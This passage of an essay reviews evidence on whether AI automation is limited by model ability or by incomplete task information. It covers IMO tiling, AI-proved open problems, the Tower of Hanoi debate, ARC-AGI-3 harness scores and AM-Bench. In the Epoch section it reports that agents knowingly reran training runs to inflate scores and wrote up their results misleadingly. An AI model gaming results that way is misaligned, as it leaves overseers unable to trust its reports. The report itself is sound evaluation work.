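*Model intelligence is no longer the constraint for automation* uses Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad as its example of a fully stated problem. A grid has 2,025 rows and 2,025 columns. Matilda covers parts of it with rectangular tiles of any size, which must follow the grid lines and not overlap. Every row and column must end up with exactly one uncovered square. The task is to find the smallest number of tiles she needs.

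The obvious arrangement leaves the uncovered squares along a diagonal. The staircase-shaped region on each side then needs 2,024 tiles, for a total of 4,048. A better arrangement is easiest to see on a four-by-four grid, where the diagonal arrangement needs six tiles. The better one leaves uncovered the second square of the first row, the fourth of the second, the first of the third and the third of the fourth. One 2-by-2 tile then fits in the middle, and four 2-by-1 tiles fit around it like the sails of a windmill, so five tiles are enough.

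On the large grid, the same pattern uses 44² = 1,936 square tiles of 45 by 45 and 4 × 44 = 176 narrower ones along the edges, for a total of 2,112. When the side n of the grid is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, which gives 5 for n = 4 and 2,025 + 90 − 3 = 2,112 for n = 2,025. Proving that no arrangement uses fewer tiles is the harder part.

According to Casper, this was the only problem at that olympiad that the leading models couldn't solve, and he concludes that the bottleneck was the model's intelligence and tools. That fits his split between easy and hard targets. It also implies that if a problem is stated in full, better models should be able to solve it without anyone rewriting the problem.

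The prediction came true within a year. AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026) that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores for their systems at that year's olympiad. The problems were new, so neither system had to solve the tiling problem, but a perfect score requires solving even the hardest question. The systems had changed since the earlier contest, but the questions were still in the same style.

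### Open problems and what people contributed

Unlike olympiad problems, open problems have no known solution, and AI systems began solving famous ones in large numbers in the second half of 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples (single cases that refute a general claim) made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Most of the AI results therefore didn't come from searching for counterexamples, which a computer can do without much insight.

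The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It is the claim that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. It came with a four-page note but no ordinary paper.

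Three days later Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI followed with its own. Herbst (2026), in *167 Years, Then a Week*, writes that computer scientists had treated the problem since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. VP ≠ VNP is about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows and columns, each has about 2.4 × 10^18 terms when written out. The minus signs allow a shortcut that finds the determinant in a few thousand multiplications. The new theorem is that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's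 size.

The clearest evidence of how much information people supplied comes from an earlier batch of 372 results, which OpenAI published on 6 October from an unreleased model. OpenAI said that almost all of them came from one agent working from one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the results were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases, and puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. So once somebody had picked a problem, a short prompt and a modest amount of computing were often enough.

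OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and the model produced nothing publishable on roughly nine out of ten. In those 3,600 or so cases, the problem was stated in full and the model still fell short. Calling them failures is a little unfair, since no person had solved these problems either, and some may have no solution of the kind anyone is looking for. But the model wasn't held back by missing documents or unclear instructions.

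People's most obvious contribution was choosing the 4,000 problems, all questions that mathematicians had already found worth asking and had expressed precisely. People also had to check that a formal statement meant what they intended. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but not that the code expresses the Riemann hypothesis. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Volunteers copied it into a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Four days after the October results were released, Leech and colleagues noted that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Even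 in mathematics, then, a formal statement can differ from what people meant, though the gap is small and experts can close it by reading a few lines of code.

Earlier human work also supplied many of the ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in another. The trick and both papers appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer thought could hardly be further apart. Mathematics does need a great deal of context, but mathematicians publish theirs, so a model can learn it in training, whereas a finance director's knowledge of this spring's costs is unpublished.

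People have barely begun to understand the results. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, independently checked the Riemann proof and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it passed without errors. He then started writing a version that a person could read, with help from three AI systems. By 22 November the draft ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements it didn't prove. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, argues that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's papers could do many new things with them. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to hand the understanding over to AI as well. That choice depends on what people think mathematics is for, and it doesn't count against the models' ability to solve a problem once somebody has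 stated it.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, a month before the olympiad that prompted Casper's essay, Apple researchers published a study that seemed to show a hard limit on tasks far simpler than these. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The researchers used puzzles so they could raise the difficulty gradually while keeping the rules the same.

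The best known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves for N disks, so 3 disks need 7 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. The prompt gave the rules and a worked example with three disks, and asked for the complete list of moves. A simulator played the moves in order, and the attempt failed if any move was illegal. Each model had 25 attempts at each number of disks.

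Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on was nearly perfect at five disks. The reasoning models' success rate began to collapse at seven or eight disks and fell to almost zero beyond that. The models also wrote out less reasoning as they approached the point of collapse, although most were far below the 64,000-token limit.

Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method into the prompt: move everything except the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and move the rest on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack. The models still failed at about the same stack sizes. This is a stricter test than the olympiad problem, because the models only had to carry out a solution they were given, rather than find one from a complete problem statement.

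Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus. Lawsen argued that flaws in the tests explained the models' apparent failures. One objection, that Apple had included unsolvable cases, was plainly correct. In another of Apple's puzzles, actors and their talent agents cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Apple scored every model as failing these cases, so a model that correctly said the puzzle was impossible would have received a zero.

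Apple's revised paper drops the impossible cases. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models were already failing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. That is a fair point about those models, but a rerun makes the failure look less like a general limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossings. It had little trouble with a two-person boat, and with a four-person boat it reliably took 100 pairs across. It struggled most with four or five pairs in a three-person boat, where few sequences of crossings work, and the length of the solution made little difference.

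The argument about the Tower of Hanoi is harder to settle. Lawsen's main objection was that models run out of space to write their answers. But at about 10 tokens a move, 8 disks need roughly 2,550 tokens and 12 disks need about 41,000, both within the 64,000-token limit. Lawsen's own calculation puts the most that would fit at 12 or 13 disks, well above the point where the models' accuracy collapsed. Lawsen therefore suggested that the models cut their answers short rather than running out of space, and quoted model output that read "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

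Some attempts may well have ended early in this way. But stopping early would leave a correct, unfinished list, and the simulator found wrong moves. With 8 disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Stopping early also wouldn't count as a problem with the instructions, since the prompt explicitly asked for the complete list.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They did very well, using under 5,000 tokens each, though Lawsen ran too few trials to say precisely how well. Shojaee and colleagues replied that programs for this puzzle are so common that a model has probably seen many in training, so writing one shows little about its reasoning. They compare it to a student who wants to use software in an exam meant to test whether the student understands integration.

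The comparison works for a study of what a model can do unaided. It works less well for agents, which normally have a command line and can run the programs they write. An agent asked for the 32,767 moves could produce them that way. The collapse is therefore evidence about the model by itself and doesn't show a limit on what an agent can get done.

The collapse has a simpler explanation than a failure to reason. Suppose a model gets each move right with the same high probability, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the puzzle is that probability raised to the power of the number of moves, so it falls as puzzles get longer.

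| Disks | Moves | Chance of success, 99% accuracy per move | Chance of success, 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

At 99% accuracy, the same model looks competent with five disks and hopeless with ten. This would also explain why supplying the method didn't help, since knowing the next step doesn't prevent mistakes in carrying it out. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes the collapse to an accumulation of small random errors. Its prompt gives the model an even more explicit method than Apple's did. To find which disk to move, the model writes the move number in binary and looks for the last 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves.

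Apple's evidence doesn't fit the simplest version of this explanation, in which the error rate is constant. Claude's first mistake came after move 100 with 10 disks, but before move 50 with 12. At a constant rate, the first mistake would come at about the same point on average, whatever the number of disks, so the rate seems to rise as the puzzle grows. When Apple removed the randomness from how DeepSeek-R1 picks its next token, the model collapsed slightly earlier, at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out only one source of error, because a model's most likely token can still be wrong.

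If small slips are the problem, a harness that catches them should help, but shortening the answers alone may not. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. It still failed at around eight disks, which is strong evidence that the output limit Lawsen described wasn't the only cause of failure. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, struggling with only four disks. In most of these trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth between the same positions without getting closer to the end, which is a failure of planning that accumulated slips don't explain.

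*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a harness that did catch the slips. It split the puzzle into single moves, gave each move to a separate agent, threw out answers that showed signs of trouble, and kept asking until one answer was a set number of votes ahead of the others. It solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

A calculation shows how voting can have such a large effect. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time, all wrong votes agree with each other, and the votes are independent. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, a wrong answer wins about once in a million moves, and the chance of finishing the whole puzzle is only 34%. With a lead of four, a wrong answer wins about once in 96 million moves, and the chance of finishing rises to 99%. Independence matters because more votes won't help if the model makes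 the same mistake every time.

Better models have also raised the limit. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), all the models tested solved the first two levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but at the fourth level all of them collapsed except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2.

The test was at fault in the impossible river crossings, but in the Tower of Hanoi the models failed even though the prompt contained everything they needed. They mostly lacked the clerical ability to follow a known procedure for hundreds of steps without a mistake, so it is too strong to conclude that they can't reason. A person writing out 1,023 moves from memory would probably make mistakes too, though someone with real disks would notice when they were about to put a large one on a small one. Much of what the million-move harness added was this kind of checking.

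### Reinventing a training method

Research is harder to judge, because a question can be clear even when it is unclear how to answer it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that is about as well specified as research gets. Each agent had to invent a new post-training technique (a way of improving a language model after its main training) that scored better than a strong existing baseline. The agents had to do everything themselves, from thinking of ideas to programming them, running experiments and interpreting the results.

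Epoch compared the contestants' results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two main contestants, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had never seen that paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 100 AI processors for 30 hours, at a cost of thousands of dollars.

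Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and part of the improvement didn't come from the method. When Epoch compared scores after similar running times and excluded that part, 15% remained, and even this seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. According to Owen's full report under the same title (2026), Fable 5 achieved only 2% of the gain, which is too little to count as an improvement.

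The write-ups gave a better impression. Both agents had repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest scores. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the true average by about 1.5 points. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also described the agents' techniques at length as if they were new and effective, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

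Both models had the relevant information about the reruns and didn't act on it. The transcripts show them recognising that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores, then doing them anyway. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The brief might not have explicitly ruled out reruns, and researchers learn such rules partly from colleagues. An explicit ban might have produced more honest write-ups, but it wouldn't have produced a better technique.

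Epoch deliberately withheld the SDPO paper, the obvious missing item, but also tested what happened when a model had it. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the paper and showed signs of recalling its details. Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments went poorly. In a separate run, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original result.

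The run with the paper is the most useful of these, because it changed only the information. If Fable 5 had lacked only the idea, the paper should have closed the gap. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck as well as having them, which seems right for these models. But Fable 5 may still have lacked information it needed, because papers often leave out practical details, such as settings that took weeks to find. Giving an agent the original researchers' code and notes would test this.

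SDPO is also a demanding comparison, because it is a published success and most research ideas fail. A fairer test would give several researchers who had never heard of SDPO the same starting code and 3,000 GPU-hours, and some of them would probably finish below 15% too. The study shows that two strong models fell well short of a good human result on one problem, but not that they did worse than a typical researcher would have.

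Epoch's task had a score, so an agent could tell whether it was making progress. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that recent progress has come on tasks of that kind, where success is easy to verify, and that in much of AI research success is harder to verify. It describes two case studies in which agents worked on research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. These failures are harder to attribute than those in Epoch's test, because experts decide whether a result is convincing partly by judgement that they seldom write down. An agent whose result doesn't convince them may lack ability, information or both.

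## ARC-AGI-3: games with no stated rules or goal

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games for testing how well AI systems cope without instructions. Nobody tells the player what the objects on the screen are, what the buttons do or how to win. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, but by December one had scored 100%. Both the models and the software around them changed in those months, and the published scores partly show how much each contributed to the improvement.

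### Chollet's definition and the first ARC tests

François Chollet, who designed the tests, set out the idea behind them in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks, given its priors (what it knows at the start), its experience (the practice it gets) and the generalisation difficulty (how far the tasks go beyond that practice). Leaving out the weights and averages in the full formula, a system that masters a task earns roughly:

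generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems reach the same standard at an equally unfamiliar game, and both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 10 units of practice and the other needs 990. This measure divides the standard reached by the total of knowledge and practice, which is 20 for the first system and 1,000 for the second, so it rates the first as 50 times as intelligent. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough practice data or built-in knowledge.

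Chollet therefore needed tasks that nobody could have practised and required only knowledge everyone has, such as the fact that objects persist and can collide. In ARC-AGI-1 (2019), the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns one into the other. According to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, and OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) used harder grids, and the winning competition score rose from 24% to 91% in a year.

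Some of that progress may have come from training on similar puzzles. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 correctly read 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. ARC Prize believes that developers' training data now includes many such puzzles, by accident or design. For the third version, it published only 25 of the 135 games and made the hidden ones harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

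### What the player gets and how scoring works

Each game is a series of levels on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours. Nothing moves until the player acts. Depending on the game, the player may be able to use up to five keys, press an undo button and click on a cell. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new rules.

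A person sees a picture, while a model in the official test gets the grid as text, along with the current level number. The official prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and then explains only how to reply, without defining what counts as winning.

ARC Prize scores each completed level by comparing the agent's number of moves with a human baseline:

level score = (baseline moves ÷ agent's moves)²

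An agent that takes 20 moves on a level where the baseline is 10 scores 25% for that level. An agent that beats the baseline can score slightly more than 100% on a level, but the total for a game can't exceed 100%. An unfinished level scores zero. Thinking doesn't count as a move, and neither do tool calls that don't affect the game. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 of the total and the last for 5/15. An agent that matches the baseline on the first four levels but never finishes the fifth scores 67%, while one that finishes all five with twice the baseline moves scores only 25%. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent failed to discover the goal.

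The baseline comes from members of the public whom ARC Prize paid to play at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game without instructions and without having seen it before. A game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 458 players. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by number of moves and uses the upper median as the baseline, which is third place if four or five finished.

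That is a demanding standard. If five of the ten finish a level, the baseline is the third-best result among everyone who tried. The baseline player can change from level to level, so the standard doesn't require anyone to have played a whole game that well. Commenters on lairv's launch-day thread *ARC-AGI-3* had complained that the original baseline, the second-best player, was even further from an average person. When ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Someone who finishes every level but needs 40% more moves than the baseline would score 51%.

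### One game, move by move

The public game ls20 shows what a player has to discover. Its first level might go like this for a person.

1. The screen shows a maze from above. In it are a small block, a patterned tile and a framed box with a shape inside. Another shape sits in the bottom-left corner of the screen, and there is a coloured bar near the edge.
2. The player presses a direction key. The block moves one step and the bar gets shorter. The player infers that they control the block and have a limited number of moves.
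3. Another key has no visible effect on the block, which is next to a differently coloured area. That area is probably a wall.
4. The player steps onto the patterned tile, and the shape in the corner changes. Looking back at the box, the player guesses that the two shapes have to match.
5. The player uses the tile until they do match, then moves the block into the box. The next level appears, which confirms the guess.

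The crucial inference is in the fourth step, where the player connects a change in one part of the screen with an object elsewhere and forms a goal. A player can also win by luck without making this inference, since random play wins this level about once in 355 attempts.

A model has to find the same connections in a list of 4,096 symbols. After the first move, it can compare the old and new lists to work out that a group of symbols has shifted. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, researchers reviewed 160 replays that showed the models' reasoning beside each move. They called one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model". In ls20, a model making this mistake could correctly report that the tile changes the shape in the corner, but decide that the shape is a score or a warning and spend its remaining moves on the wrong goal. The researchers also saw models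 abandon correct theories and keep wrong ones.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, played differently. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play and plan moves. In ls20, such a rule might link the tile to the corner shape and the corner shape to the box, the connection a person makes in the fourth step.

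### Scores from March to December 2026

ARC Prize now reports official scores with two general-purpose harnesses, defined in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Neither contains advice about the games. The table gives official scores. It lists the earliest ones under the standard heading because they come from a similarly minimal setup, which ARC Prize described as having no harness.

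| 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% | – |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | – |
| March | Grok-4.20 | 0.10% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
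| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the "max" reasoning setting and 99.9% at "high". The December figures come from the results ARC Prize released on the 4th, as reported in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had already reported the perfect score in November.

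The launch scores were very low, even allowing for the harsh formula. If every game had five levels, a model could score 0.5% by matching the baseline on the first level of about four of the test's 55 games and finishing no other levels.

Harnesses that people build specifically for these games need separate treatment, because part of the intelligence may be the builder's. NVIDIA (2026) reported in August that its AVO agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but the two figures probably aren't comparable, because the 100% was on the public games and the 30% matches the model's official score on hidden ones. ARC Prize keeps public-game scores off its official leaderboard, and has released a program that gets 100% on those games by replaying human moves. The best competition entry on hidden games, by the company Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

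### Missing ability or unsuitable format

The low scores of early 2026 could mean that models lacked the ability to find a goal on their own, and that users make up for this when they write careful instructions. People did far better than models with almost the same information. ARC Prize also reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of the game TR87 by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize concludes that models could read the screen and use the controls but lacked a strategy, which the harness supplied for some games but not others.

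That conclusion is too strong. The Duke harness also let the model search its record of past moves with Python code, so the improvement on TR87 could have come from better memory. The experiment does show that the model can read text grids, but not whether it needed a strategy or only access to what it had already seen.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) is the main evidence for the competing explanation, that the format handicapped the models. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again each time from past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that limit holds at most 42 screens. The sixth level of one public game, vc33, takes about 50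 moves, so the harness could drop the start of the level before the model finished it.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletion. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. The model was given no information about the rules or goals, so the gain came entirely from preserving what it had worked out for itself. Chollet accepted the change. The Decoder reports that he considers such settings fair if they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to every customer.

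The harness therefore caused much of Sol's poor result. But even with its memory restored, Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for an average tester, so there was also a gap in ability. That gap was much smaller than the official score of 7.8% suggested.

The visual format may also have made the gap look larger. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of grids. People have an advantage in number of moves on the originals, but they had none on the text versions. Some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, so the copies aren't exact and may have lost some of what made the games hard. If the finding holds, part of the human lead came from seeing patterns on a screen rather than from working out what to aim for.

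Astra's two scores revived the argument. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, emphasises the jump from 62.7% with the standard harness to 99.9% with the adapter. Those two runs also used different reasoning settings, but even with both at "max", Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. The difference between models with similar harnesses is even larger. With its reasoning kept, Sol, an older model, scored 38.3% at its "max" setting on the easier public games, while Astra scored 98.6% on the hidden ones. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games and Astra scored 62.7%.

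Whether the standard or the adapter score better measures ability depends on whether note-taking counts as part of that ability. A person who forgot their thoughts after each key press would also play badly, which favours the adapter score. But the standard harness lets a model write notes, and deciding what will matter later is a skill. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard harness, 11 points above GPT-6.2 Astra.

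The adapter results show that by late 2026 the best models could efficiently infer the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels. These results are evidence against the view that agents need careful instructions because they can't find goals unaided.

One possible explanation is practice on similar games. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Scoring by moves also leaves out most of the factors that Chollet's own definition divides by. It counts the experience an agent gets inside a game but not any similar games in its training, so a heavily trained model and an untrained one would get the same score for the same moves. It doesn't count computing either. Astra's 99.9% run cost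 $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers between $13 and $21 for each game they played.

The other explanation is that the games leave out less than they seem to. Everything a player needs to find the goal is in the game, every move gets an immediate response, and reaching a new level confirms a correct guess. Someone who asks an agent for board slides usually states a goal but leaves out details that may not be in any file. The agent can't submit twenty decks to see which one the board accepts, but it can ask the user. ARC-AGI-3 gives players nobody to ask, so even a perfect score isn't evidence that an agent will ask its user the right question.

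## Experiments that remove information from the task

ARC-AGI-3 has no version with instructions, so we can't tell from its scores how much difference instructions make. Two groups of researchers measured this more directly by taking tasks that agents can do, deleting parts of the description and running the agents again. Success rates fell steeply in both experiments, but it is harder to tell how much of the drop was due to shortcomings in the agents.

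### What AM-Bench removes

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 tasks from two earlier benchmarks. The tasks include setting permissions on a folder, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs. Each task has one full description and six incomplete ones. The researchers ran each description three times with every combination of five models and four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

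Each incomplete description is weak in one kind of information:

- Goal information tells the agent what to produce and when the job is finished.
- Context information identifies the files, sources and tools to use. This is narrower than the usual meaning of "context".
- Constraint information sets out what the agent may and may not do, such as which records are off limits.

The information is either ambiguous, so that several readings are reasonable, or missing. In the full version of one task, the agent has to count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the instruction is "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file." The version with a missing goal includes the file's location and some restrictions, but no job to do. The grading program accepts only the line count in all three versions.

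A run succeeds if the agent completes the original task and breaks none of the original restrictions. The table shows percentages of runs.

| Description | Completed the task | Kept to the restrictions | Succeeded | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 |
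| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 |

Without a clear goal or context, agents mostly left the original task undone. They used the most tokens when the context was ambiguous, 181,000 a run compared with 107,000 for the full description, probably because they were comparing possible sources. Without clear constraints, they finished about as often as with the full description but broke rules.

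### How much the scoring explains

The 0% for missing constraints is the weakest evidence against the agents, although it looks like the worst result. In one of these tasks, the agent has to find times for a meeting. The full description forbids opening a "validation packet", and the tool that opens the packet carries a warning that it exposes protected credentials. The incomplete version leaves out both the ban and the warning, and tells the agent to use any validation material "that appears useful". An agent that follows this suggestion fails, but a careful employee would probably have opened the packet too.

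Ambiguous constraints are a fairer test. The ambiguous version of the same meeting task still bans clearly secret material, while the tool's description presents the packet as part of the final submission. This gives a cautious agent a reason to stop and ask, but agents asked in only 5.8% of runs with ambiguous constraints.

Nobody could guess from a file's location that the user wants its lines counted, so when the goal is missing, the sensible response is to ask. Huang and colleagues never answered the agents' questions, so an agent that asked and waited for a reply failed. With missing goals, agents asked in 31.8% of runs, succeeded in 12.5%, and did both in about 1.5%. Even if asking counts as a success, agents failed in about 57% of runs, which is a lot when the description states no goal. However, the Codex harness ran in a non-interactive mode, where an agent has less reason to expect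 a reply.

The researchers also estimated how much answering the agents' questions would have helped. For every run in which the agent asked a question, they substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the full description. When goals were missing, success rose from 12.5% to an estimated 36.6%, but when constraints were missing, it reached only 3.2% because agents rarely asked. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the user supplies everything missing and that the agent then does as well as if it had known from the start.

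The 300-second time limit matters much less. It stopped 9.5% of runs with ambiguous context, the condition it affected most. Even if all of those runs had succeeded with more time, the success rate in that condition would have been at most about 37%, less than half the rate with full information.

### Why two GPT models lost their lead

With full descriptions, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates, at about 84% and 82%, but DeepSeek V4 Flash also scored about 82%. On average across the six incomplete descriptions, DeepSeek V4 Flash led with 24.8%, followed by GLM-5.3 with 23.7% and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 19.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna came last, with 17.0% and 13.6%, and trailed DeepSeek V4 Flash by much more than they had led it with full descriptions.

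The run records rule out some explanations. The GPT models rarely ran out of time, doing so in about 1% of their runs or less. They also didn't break rules unusually often. Each finished the task but broke a rule in about 22% of runs, compared with 24% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Unanswered questions don't explain the ranking either, because the five models stay in the same order when the researchers estimate what answers would have added.

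The GPT models mostly fell behind because they ended runs without doing the original task. This happened in 60% of Sol's runs and 64% of Luna's, compared with 47% to 51% for the other three models. The difference was largest when context was missing, where DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts in 58% of cases, compared with 20% for Luna and 15% for Sol.

Much of Sol's drop comes from one harness, NanoBot, where Sol averaged 6.9% on the incomplete descriptions, Luna 4.9% and GLM-5.3 30.6%. Without NanoBot, Sol's average would be 20.4%, close to DeepSeek V4 Pro's 21.0% and GLM-5.3's 21.5%, though Luna would still be last with 16.6%. Some runs may also have failed because of procedure rather than results. In one NanoBot run, Sol's report passed the output checks, but the run failed because Sol had skipped a required call that lists the available tools and had used an alternative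 dashboard.

The breakdowns fit the idea that the GPT models follow detailed instructions well and explore too little without them, but don't establish it. DeepSeek V4 Flash overtakes Sol in the ranking if incomplete descriptions make up more than about a fifth of the total score.

### What agents recover by asking

In *LHAW* (February 2026), Pu, Lee and colleagues made 285 incomplete task descriptions from benchmarks of software repair, office work and tool use. They gave agents a simulated user who answered questions.

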